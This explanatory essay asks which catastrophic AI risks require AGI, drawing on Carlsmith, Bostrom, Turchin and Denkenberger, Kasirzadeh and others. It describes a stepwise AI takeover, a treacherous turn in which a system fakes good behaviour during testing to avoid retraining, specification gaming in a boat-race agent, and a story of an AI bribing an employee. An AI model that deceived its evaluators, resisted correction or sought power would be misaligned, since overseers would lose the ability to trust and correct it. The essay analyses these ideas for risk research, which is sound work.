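To apply the AGI-only test, the harm needs a description that leaves out AGI: "Within 50 years, nearly everyone permanently loses any say over how the world is run." Suppose AGI means AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, which is METR's definition, and the baseline is the most capable system short of that. The steps are roughly these:

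| Step | Ability it needs | Could something short of AGI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deploys the system | Usefulness in ordinary work | Yes |
| It gains computers and money | Hacking, trading or fraud | Probably, with specialist systems |
| It avoids early correction | Deception and knowledge of how people monitor it | Probably |
| It keeps factories and power stations running | The work of the people who run them now | Only if those people cooperate or the work is already automated |
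| It defeats a determined response | Planning against opponents who change tactics | Unclear |
| The parts work together | Coordination | Unclear |

The fourth step depends on the state of the world as well as on the AI system. Carlsmith points out that automated infrastructure would be much easier for an AI system to control, and that the world may have much more of it by the time dangerous systems exist. If people automate their factories, ports and armies with thousands of narrow systems, a would-be ruler only has to seize control of those systems. Takeover could therefore stop requiring AGI even if AI gets no better at taking over.

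Better defences, by contrast, raise the level of ability that an AI needs to take over. Carlsmith expects people to have much better tools for detecting and containing misbehaving AI, including some that use AI. Whether takeover needs AGI therefore depends on the state of the world at the time.

The procedure also requires a search for other routes to the same harm, such as a takeover by many AI systems. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single person or institution rules the world, and people could end up in the same position among many competing AI systems. If none of those systems is an AGI, the harm depends on AGI only if the group as a whole counts as an AGI.

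A small group of people could also seize power and keep it permanently by using obedient AI, with no goals of its own, for policing, surveillance and war. Nearly everyone would lose their say, which fits the description above, so the scenario fails the strict version of the test. If the description said "everyone" instead of "nearly everyone", human rulers would no longer fit it, and the case for AGI would be much stronger.

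The probability version of the case looks stronger, but nobody has the numbers needed to assess it. Carlsmith's original estimate implies about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems in his first step can be built (5% divided by 65%). He doesn't say how much of this comes from systems that would count as AGI. Even if four-fifths did, a ban on AGI would probably remove less than four-fifths of the risk, because companies that could not build AGI would probably rely more heavily on the most capable systems still allowed, and some of those would be dangerous too.

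### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is a scenario in which a system cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win. He uses it to answer the objection that people would notice a dangerous system early and fix it before it could take over.

Suppose a system has long-term objectives that its developers would reject, and understands that they are testing it. It behaves well so that they will deploy it instead of retraining or scrapping it, because it can do more for its objectives once deployed. Its test results then look the same as those of a safe system. Carlsmith adds that training can make this worse, because a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that its developers would detect.

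He also expects fewer warnings as systems improve, whether or not they get safer, because more capable systems can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch. The period of obvious misbehaviour might be very short, since a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand the disadvantages of getting caught.

Some of this takes little intelligence. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast a population of simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program moved the mutant to an isolated test environment, measured its replication rate, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms could not plan or understand what a test was, but they evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test inputs, they evolved to only sometimes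 perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them escaped deletion.

Deciding when to turn is harder, because the system must compare its own strength with the likely response. A system that overestimates itself would turn too early, and so might one that expects a rival AI to move first and prefers a poor chance to none. These attempts would probably fail, but they could still do a lot of damage, and the systems behind them might be well short of AGI. So a treacherous turn does not need AGI, though a successful one might, for the same reasons as any takeover.

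The treacherous turn matters more for the evidence than for the test itself, because if the theory is right, good behaviour by today's systems is weak evidence of how AGI would behave. The theory is also hard to refute, since a safe system and one that is waiting for a chance to turn on people look alike. It does make one prediction that can be checked. Carlsmith expects that if sophisticated systems would deceive people, simpler ones will do so clumsily first, like children whose lies adults can easily spot.

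### Recursive self-improvement

The other candidate for an AGI-only risk is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself, uses its new abilities to improve itself again, and so on. *The Problem*, an essay calling for an aggressive policy response to the danger of superintelligence, argues that systems with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. On this view, AGI is the important threshold because reaching it starts this process.

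Carlsmith separates recursive self-improvement from several ideas that people often confuse with it. AI progress could be very fast, or much faster than past trends suggest, without any system improving itself. Fast progress may or may not leave one company or system far ahead of the rest. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research, could involve many systems improving one another's successors.

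Whether such a process keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose the first round raises a system's ability by 10 points, and each later round gains r times as much as the one before it. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 points. If r is 1.1, the tenth round alone adds about 24 points, and the total grows without limit. In real research, r would not stay constant. It might start above 1 and fall as the easy improvements run out. Carlsmith says that anyone who predicts an explosion has to justify it, because feedback loops can also fade. Improvement also takes computers, data and trial and error, and some of the trial and error has to wait for results from the physical world.

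Self-improvement is not a harm in itself, so it enters the AGI-only test as a step towards a harm, such as a takeover. This step requires skill at AI research, which is one occupation. A system that designed better AI than any human could, and did nothing else, would be narrow AI. If it built an AGI that then took over, the catastrophe would depend on AGI even though narrow AI started it. Someone could reply that AI research is too varied for any narrow system, since it involves choosing problems, running experiments and working out why they failed. If so, AGI would be needed at the start as well.

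A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, argues that strongly self-modifying agents would probably emerge in a world that already had general, superintelligent-level capabilities, by which time they would be much less useful. In that case, superintelligence would not come from a single agent recursively improving itself.

The argument that AI could take over does not depend on rapid progress either. Carlsmith thinks serious risks can arise without any of these kinds of rapid progress. Rapid progress would, however, leave less time to respond. If a few months separated the first clear warnings from a highly capable system, researchers and governments would have little chance to act on them.

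### What the research on AGI risk can show

These arguments are mostly thought experiments, and so is much of the academic literature. Of the 16 articles in the 2021 review by McLean and colleagues, eight were philosophical discussions, five used some kind of modelling, two assessed existing legal and risk-management frameworks, and one was a survey.

The review can't show that any of its risks are specific to AGI, because it excluded articles that dealt only with narrow AI, just as a study of injuries among skiers can't show that only skiers break their legs. McLean and colleagues say in their introduction that narrow AI does not currently pose a significant threat to humanity, but they take this premise from earlier work and don't test it in the review.

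Its six categories of risk can still go through the test one at a time:

| Category | What it covers | Could simpler AI cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI removing itself from human control | Failed containment, during development or later | Partly. Computer viruses spread beyond their authors' control, but they don't plan |
| Unsafe goals | Goals that people set badly, or that AGI fails to keep safe as it improves itself | Yes, if people set them badly |
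| Development of unsafe AGI | A race to be first that produces poor-quality systems | Yes. Companies can rush any product |
| Poor ethics, morals and values | Systems with the wrong morals, or none | Yes. A spam filter has no morals |
| Inadequate management | Shortcomings in law and risk management | Yes |
| Existential risks | Dangers to humanity as a whole | Depends on the pathway |

Inadequate management is the clearest case of a risk that doesn't require AGI, because McLean and colleagues note that regulation and risk management already lag behind narrow AI. Unsafe goals are nearly as clear a case. Carlsmith describes an AI system that was supposed to complete a boat race but was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course, so it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The fault is the same as in stories about a superintelligence that follows its instructions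 to disaster, though the stakes are lower. A lack of morals is harmless in a spam filter but might not be in a simple targeting program.

The remaining categories, escape from control and existential risk, are the takeover scenario under other names. The categories as a whole therefore add little beyond the takeover argument to the case that some catastrophes need AGI, partly because so few of the articles described what their AGI would do. McLean and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation, since most formal methods of risk assessment need some description of the tasks and goals involved.

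*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on superintelligence, creates the same difficulty for the view it supports. It describes 13 ways superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with cases where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm. These precedents make the worries easier to believe, but the more of them there are, the weaker the claim that the *kind* of failure is peculiar to superintelligence. A defender of that claim then has to argue from the scale of the harm instead.

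### An imagined combat aircraft

The review found no published work on AGI in defence, although a 2017 survey had identified 45 active AGI projects, nine of them with military connections. Most of the same researchers then studied a hypothetical combat drone system run by AGI.

*It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) used a method called Work Domain Analysis-Broken Nodes. The analyst maps the system, from its overall purposes down to its physical parts, then "breaks" one item at a time and works out what would go wrong. The fuller 2024 study by Salmon and colleagues added Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork-Broken Links, in which the analyst maps the tasks, the people and machines that do them, and the information they share, then breaks the connections between them. For example, the analyst breaks the link between the aircraft and its human commander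 and asks what the aircraft would do without the commander's latest orders.

Salmon and colleagues conclude in the 2024 study that existing defence design processes can manage most of the sub-optimal performance risks, but that the other four of the five risk categories need new controls. They single out goal alignment and super-intelligence as risks that are new to conventional safety management. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same aircraft, found that the most critical risks come from an AGI that pursues its goals at the expense of all the system's other intended values, or that becomes too intelligent for people to manage.

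A risk can be new to safety engineers without depending on AGI. Goal alignment is new to them mainly because older machines did not learn their objectives, and the boat-racing program shows that even a very simple learning system can be misaligned. Super-intelligence depends on AGI only because the category is defined that way. Enfeeblement can happen without AGI, since pilots can lose their flying skills by relying on an ordinary autopilot.

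The analysts could have learned more by repeating both methods on the same aircraft with a narrow autopilot in place of the AGI and seeing which risks disappeared from the list. Without that comparison, a long list of risks is weak evidence that they depend on AGI. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues) applied the broken-links method to an imagined AGI in charge of a road transport system and identified 363 risks, but some of them presumably apply to any software that runs traffic lights.

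### Rules based on intended purpose

AGI has no particular application, which makes it awkward for legislators but is also an argument for treating it as a special case. Many risk rules grade a product by its intended purpose, so a program that screens job applicants gets stricter treatment than one that recommends films, and AGI would fit none of the grades. Risk-management standards have a related problem. McLean and colleagues report that one article in their review found the main global standard, ISO 31000, vulnerable to unanticipated risks when applied to AGI.

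But a rule that relies on intended purpose already works poorly for a chatbot that one person uses to plan a holiday and another uses to interpret a blood test. Today's general-purpose AI causes this problem because it has many uses, even though it isn't AGI. An AGI might also pursue purposes of its own, and knowing what its developer intended would then be of little use to a regulator.

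## The case that simpler AI can cause catastrophe

An AI system that tried to take over the world would have to be good at many things, because people would attack it wherever it was weak. But a system might need only one dangerous skill to contribute to a disaster. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) describes several dozen ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which it defines as human extinction or the end of civilisation. Many of them involve AI that can't do most of what people do.

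### Catastrophes at each level of AI

Turchin and Denkenberger arrange their scenarios in a table whose rows are levels of AI. Narrow AI comes first. Next is "young AI", which is more capable than most people and can improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. "Mature AI" has already taken over the Earth. The columns show whose actions cause the catastrophe, such as people who make mistakes, people who want to kill, the AI itself, or several parties whose decisions combine badly. The level of AI gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare, and the cause shows whom to watch. These are some of the entries for narrow AI, with the skill each one seems to need:

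| Scenario | Whose actions cause it | What the AI must be good at |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in critical infrastructure | People who make mistakes | Running a power station or a dam |
| Wrong command to a robotic army | People who make mistakes | Carrying out military orders |
| Misuse of biotechnology | People who want to kill | Biology |
| Swarms of killer drones | People who want to kill | Flying and recognising targets |
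| One state gains a decisive advantage over the rest | People who knowingly take risks | Weapons research, intelligence or strategy |
| Ransomware that pays people to improve it | The AI | Spreading, extorting and paying |

Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI with only one skill could cause a catastrophe, because a narrow system can be superhuman in its own domain and some domains are dangerous. A program that is superhuman at finding flaws in software might hurt people, unlike one that is superhuman at chess. They add that methods for controlling a superintelligence probably wouldn't work on narrow AI, which depends on people. For example, teaching a drone good values wouldn't change the orders a general gives it.

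The risk from malware, for example, can grow even if AI does not improve. The damage depends on how many machines a virus infects and what those machines control, so a virus that is a nuisance on desktop computers could be deadly in self-driving cars. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the threat to be greater if superintelligence arrives late, because more dangerous hardware will be online by then.

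Their idea of narrow AI is rather broad. The malware they describe might model its surroundings, adapt to many kinds of hardware and chat with its victims. Those are a lot of abilities for a system built for one task, and today someone would probably build it from a general-purpose model. So the example supports the claim that catastrophic malware doesn't require AGI, but it doesn't show that a single-task program would be enough. Oddly, the ransomware also counts as narrow AI even though it keeps improving, because it hires people to write the improvements.

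Turchin and Denkenberger also concede that malware affecting only one of the areas they discuss, such as home robots or factories, would not cause extinction. Extinction would require many viruses to strike together, or one to reach almost every computer, and somebody would have to design the malware for maximum damage. If such malware appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and owners could switch off the most vulnerable machines. They think small killer drones are more likely to make the world unstable than to cause a global catastrophe by themselves.

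A sceptic can therefore accept that narrow AI could kill ten million people and still believe that only AGI could cause human extinction. People also disagree about which danger deserves more attention. Chin cites an argument that resources should go to reducing the risks of "peripheral systems and savant software" instead of the hypothetical risks of superintelligence.

### Specialised tools for biology

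The best evidence on what a specialised system can do comes from biology. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, describe AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" systems trained on biological data. Some predict protein shapes, and others propose new proteins or stretches of DNA.

In 2026, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used such models to design complete viruses. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people, and the researchers used a natural phage called ΦX174 as their template. According to Outlook India's *What We Know About AI-Created Viruses Never Seen In Nature*, they synthesised nearly 300 of the proposed genomes, and 16 produced viable viruses. One of these packages its DNA with a protein only distantly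 related to the template's, and the new phages quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural phage. The models work only on genetic sequences, so they are far from AGI.

AI-designed phages are also far from being pandemic pathogens. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found no published study in which researchers confirmed that a novel human pathogen designed by AI worked. A pathogen capable of mass harm would probably need several traits together, such as efficient replication in people, easy transmission and the ability to evade immunity, and a new sequence does not guarantee any of them. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that the viable phages from one of these models, Evo 2, stay close to known sequences.

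Safeguards on such models may not hold. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Another team later restored some of the missing ability with further training, though Chan and colleagues describe the result as modest. Excluding data seems to slow misuse more than prevent it.

Chan and colleagues report 1,107 of these tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 of the most advanced, which rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needs a closer look). Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. The ratings measure how much a tool could help with misuse, not how likely anyone is to try.

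How much a tool helps also depends on who has it. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a think tank, thought that general-purpose models may lower the barriers for many more users, while specialised biological tools may extend what sophisticated users can do. A protein-design tool is not much use to someone who can't run a laboratory. According to Chan and colleagues, lone individuals are still limited by their own skill, while organised groups can pool expertise and equipment. States gain less in relative terms because they could already do so much, though even a small improvement may matter more for them.

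Lack of laboratory skill still appears to be an obstacle. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 novices in which access to general-purpose models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks. They also cite an analysis according to which this obstacle is overstated.

The earlier example was a newly engineered pathogen that kills more than ten million people within two years. A skilled group could choose the goal, use specialised AI tools for part of the design and do the laboratory work itself. None of these steps requires AGI, so the scenario fails the strict version of the test. It may not require AI at all, since a well-funded state might manage without it.

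The probability version is harder to settle. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) concluded that neither language models nor biological tools posed an immediate risk, and criticised the existing studies as often speculative. Since then the evidence has become more worrying, mostly about work done on a computer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative ran a tabletop exercise about a fictional pandemic made with the help of AI, and concluded that the scenario was plausible and deserved near-term action. Experts can use such an exercise to judge whether a scenario is coherent, but not whether its yearly probability is one in a hundred or one in a million.

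### Military and nuclear decisions

Unlike specialised tools, which do harm when somebody chooses to misuse them, automated weapons could do harm even when nobody wants a war. Turchin and Denkenberger describe nuclear weapons as among the most automated weapon systems, because planners have to make nearly all the decisions in advance. An early warning sets off a prepared sequence that leaves leaders minutes to decide. Computer mistakes have been a major cause of nuclear near misses, and people have had to step in. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

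In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be a false alarm, partly because the computer showed only a handful of missiles and a real first strike would have been far larger. A narrow system trained to spot launches would not make that comparison. With permission to act on a false alarm, it could start a war despite having very little ability. In this case, limited understanding makes the AI more dangerous, and a more general system might be safer in the same job.

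*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical failure with drones. Countries use AI to command fleets of tens of millions of drones and write their "red lines" into the software. A border violation triggers an attack, which crosses another country's red line and triggers another attack, and so on. Leaders could slow this down, but that is difficult and makes them look weak. The AI has to coordinate drones extremely well, but it needs no political opinions or goals of its own.

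Starting the war in this story clearly doesn't require AGI, but the extinction might, because killing almost everyone is harder for simple systems. Drones run out of fuel and ammunition, so somebody or something has to keep supplying them after most people are dead. In the story, countries have already automated much of their mining, manufacturing and defence. A collection of narrow systems could perhaps do all that, although keeping it running through a world war would take a lot of improvisation.

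Evidence on real military AI is thinner than the evidence on biology, and consists mostly of history and expert judgement. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops attended by more than 300 people, uses a standard formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI could raise all three terms. It can give attackers new capabilities, make complicated systems harder to understand, and leave people less time to respond. Because the terms multiply, modest increases compound: if each rose by 50%, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high. Nobody can measure the terms precisely, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how AI could make a war much more likely without any single alarming advance. The organisation recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with AI for high-risk uses such as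 military decision support and systems close to nuclear weapons.

Accidental nuclear war fails the strict version of the AGI-only test because it could have happened in 1983 with no modern AI. The useful measure is how much AI adds to the risk, and automation could raise the risk whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

### Slow accumulation

Some harms can occur without malicious intent or an accident. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could destroy humanity's prospects. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligence causes a sudden, enormous event, as in stories about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor.

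The two hypotheses differ in how the damage spreads. In one, a single superintelligence disrupts nearly every system at once and becomes harder to stop with each gain it makes. In the accumulative hypothesis, many sources of disruption each affect a limited part of society, such as banking or news. Their effects amplify one another, and each disruption leaves society less able to repair the damage from the next.

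Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", whose letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Fake content has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered within about a month, but in the story markets crash, riots follow, people no longer trust official information, and governments busy with their own crises can't cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

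Kasirzadeh says that the argument applies to AGI, superintelligence or narrower systems with extreme abilities in particular domains. In the story, few of the hoped-for new jobs appear because AI maintains and improves itself, which would take fairly advanced AI. But most of the other pressures could come from existing technology or modest improvements to it.

The AGI-only test is hard to apply when pressures on a society accumulate. Suppose a society can absorb 10 units of stress before it collapses, and five AI-related pressures each add 2.2 units. The total is 11, so it collapses. Without any one of them the total is 8.8 and it survives. Each pressure is necessary for the collapse, and none is close to sufficient. If mass unemployment is the only one that requires AGI, this collapse depends on AGI, although AGI contributed only a fifth of the stress. But if a sixth pressure from simpler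 AI could have taken its place, AGI was not necessary. A society under enough strain could collapse from whichever pressure came next, so a tester has to consider which other pressures were present.

The main objection to this route is that civilisations have collapsed before and people have recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to be global, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since it also helped countries recover from the pandemic. The accumulative route is therefore a strong argument that AI could cause catastrophe without AGI, and a less certain one that it could cause existential catastrophe.

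Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail how separate harms could reinforce one another. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, starts by assuming away the usual ingredients of a takeover story: no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has an insatiable goal. The argument then has three steps:

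1. AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
2. These harms interact, so the total is much worse than their sum.
3. The total is bad enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, where Bales argues that some harms damage society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality can provoke unrest and weaken the state. A run of emergencies can exhaust the state, as the peaks of COVID-19 left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people can buy protection, through private hospitals or gated communities, so they have less reason to fix the underlying problems. Disagreement about what is happening also prevents people from agreeing on a response.

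Bales then gives three ways in which this could become existential. Power could become concentrated in a few people or countries for a very long time, competition could push organisations to hand most decisions to AI until no person is really in charge, or an AI takeover could succeed where it would otherwise have failed. Extreme concentration of power doesn't appear to need AGI, since dictators have achieved it without AGI. Handing over most decisions comes closer to needing it, because AI would have to do a very wide range of work, though perhaps badly. The takeover is the most interesting case for the test, because simpler AI could turn it from a catastrophe that needs AGI into one that doesn't. A society in crisis notices less and coordinates poorly, and it may already have given AI systems a lot of power, so a system would need less ability to defeat it.

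Bales presents all of this as plausible enough to investigate, not as a forecast, and deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as better cyber defence. This is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it can't show how likely a polycrisis is. The distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks has spread nonetheless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses it to divide its systemic risks, and counts mass unemployment, concentration of power and enfeeblement as accumulative.

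### Extinction, sorted by who intends it

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy for people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask how. They sort every case in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill. The intention can be to kill only some people, so a war that gets out of hand counts as intentional. There are five categories, and a scenario that fits several goes into the earliest one. Each has a story, and the stories differ a lot in how capable the AI must be:

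| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Does it need AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over nearly all work and politics, farmland gives way to solar panels, and people starve | Probably, since the robots can do almost every job |
| States | Automated drone fleets escalate a border conflict into a world war | Not to start the war, perhaps to finish it |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases a pathogen | For the companies' independence, but not for the pathogen |
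| Individuals | Groups who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in realistic simulations | Unclear, because it depends on how much the simulator must understand |
| AI itself | A social media system obtains AGI, takes control of the internet and many robots, and later wipes people out | Yes |

Only the story about AI itself mentions AGI by name, so the taxonomy seems to depend on AGI less than it does. A robot workforce that does almost everything would be AGI under most definitions, even if the story doesn't use the term. But a category of risk requires AGI only if every route to catastrophe in it does, and each story describes just one route. Companies have started wars and released dangerous substances without a robot workforce.

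The case for needing AGI is strongest in the category where AI itself intends to kill everyone, because it would have to overcome people's resistance. But in Critch and Tsimerman's story, even this kind of catastrophe starts with a narrow system. The system has learned to imitate people and picked up something like their desire to survive, and it bribes and frightens an employee into handing over an AGI's code. They also remark that the line between narrow AI and AGI is "always a judgement call", and in the story companies secretly pass off AGI as narrow AI to avoid restrictions.

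The stories describe how a catastrophe could happen, without assigning probabilities. Each has many steps, so each is unlikely to happen exactly as written. They are much more useful for finding which step would need AGI than for deciding how worried to be.

### When people supply the general ability

Carlsmith's argument about takeover assumes AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power. One reply is that the AI needs only the capability, because people are already good at planning and understand power. An intelligence agency could use a system that is superb at hacking and persuasion but has no goals, while the agency's officers decide whom to attack, when to hide and how to respond when something goes wrong. The Stuxnet worm worked roughly this way, with people doing all the planning.

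If this is right, a catastrophe could come well before AI has goals of its own, and it could be permanent. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that narrow AI could give the secret service of a nuclear superpower a decisive advantage over every rival, because such a service already has armed forces behind it and plenty of information and money. The resulting world government might be an oppressive dictatorship, which Bostrom counts as an existential risk. That weakens the objection that simpler AI can do only recoverable harm, although Turchin and Denkenberger also think such a society would be fragile and might collapse.

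A defender of the AGI-only test could reply that the catastrophe still requires general intelligence, and that people supply it, because the officers and their software can together do everything an AGI could do.

When people use narrow AI to cause harm, they supply the general intelligence themselves, but this doesn't make the harm dependent on AGI. If a skilled group with a narrow tool counted as AGI, most armies, large companies and intelligence agencies would already count. There would then be no world without AGI to compare with, so the test couldn't separate risks that depend on AGI from those that don't. The test therefore has to treat people's general abilities as part of the baseline. By that standard, a harm that ten biologists could cause with specialised software doesn't depend on AGI.

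The group and the AGI also differ in ways that matter for prevention. People have to be recruited, and they can refuse, talk or get arrested. If each member of a conspiracy has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a group of 100 would keep the secret about 37% of the time and a group of ten about 90% of the time. An AGI that replaced 90 of the conspirators would therefore make the plot far more likely to succeed, even though the larger group could have carried it out without any AGI. One officer can also direct only so many operations at once, a limit that a copied system doesn't have.

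General-purpose agents, which combine planning and memory with the ability to use other software, are taking over some of the work that people did. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, treats these agents' use of specialised biological tools as a separate risk. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, which helped junior researchers plan and successfully carry out gene-editing experiments. Harvard's Belfer Center also attributes the risk to the combination of frontier models, biological data and manufacturing.

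An agent that connects narrow tools may provide the generality they lack before anyone would call it AGI. The combination amounts to the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues describe if the agent runs the project, and to people with very good tools if people run it. The biological model could be the same in both cases.

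## The case against using AGI as the dividing line

The most basic objection to sorting risks by whether they need AGI is that people don't agree on what AGI is. An agent that connects narrow tools may or may not count, for example, but a pathogen made with its help would be equally deadly either way. Even if people agreed on a definition, dangerous abilities might arrive before general ones. Some critics also think the idea of AGI draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing.

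### One system, several verdicts

Whether a model is AGI depends on what the definition measures. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined a common argument, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from sources published in 2024 and 2025, the paper reached a different verdict for different types of definition:

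| What the definition measures | Were the models of 2024–25 AGI? |
|---|---|
| Results on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the set is broad enough |
| Ability to replace workers | Unclear without evidence from workplaces |
| Position on a scale of depth and breadth | No |
| The full range of human mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning unfamiliar skills | No |

Definitions based on a chosen set of tasks are the easiest to meet, because whoever says AGI has arrived usually picks the tasks. One researcher selected, grouped and scored all the definitions, so the table is better evidence that verdicts can differ than of how most experts would score each definition.

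Comparing AI with a "well-educated adult" can support opposite verdicts on the same model, because a model can be better than most educated adults at algebra and still fall far short of them overall. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison, defining AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, memory, vision and hearing, and gives each area 10 points. Only a score of 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experiences.

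The verdict can also depend on how testers run a single test. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI puzzles then in use. On the next version, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one set-up and 62.7% in another. The higher-scoring set-up let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The standard test deletes that reasoning after every move so that testers can compare models from different companies fairly. Which score is right depends on whether you count that memory as part of the system or as outside help.

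### Has AGI already arrived?

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, set different thresholds for AGI. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can also do exceptional things such as developing new scientific theories or composing symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. To pass his proposed test for minimal AGI, a system must succeed at every typical human cognitive task, and then teams of people with full access to it must fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

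In September 2026 Legg said it was too early to declare that AGI had been achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans (quoted in Marcus 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). It would have to be able to develop a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or create a new genre of art, and he would also require the physical skills of elite athletes. He has suggested testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity (The News International 2026, *New AGI benchmark*).

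No single person has met Hassabis's standard. In January he thought AI was "nowhere near" it and might need another five to ten years. By October he expected AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

Other people think AGI is already here. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues, argued in *Nature* that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They would consider Hassabis's standard much too high. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think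 the best language models have met the first two, and that few people meet the third.

A system that can shut down a power station is dangerous however it works out what to do. A sceptic can object that similar answers may come from very different processes, since engineers built language models to predict text and nobody built the human mind. That difference matters a lot to whether a model thinks, but less to the risk it poses.

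Some of the people who say AGI has arrived profit from it. The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim in September 2026 based on Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes his company has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Siegler notes that the label was also once a legal trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

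Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI also decides when anyone can say it has arrived, which can affect company valuations and regulation. A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, but the paper recommends recording who wrote each definition, who gains from it and who may revise it.

### How the definition changes the test

If AGI doesn't exist yet, the AGI-only test is easy to apply to harms that AI has already caused. They all fail, because they happened without AGI. If AGI does exist, any harm since it arrived might have depended on it, so someone has to check each one.

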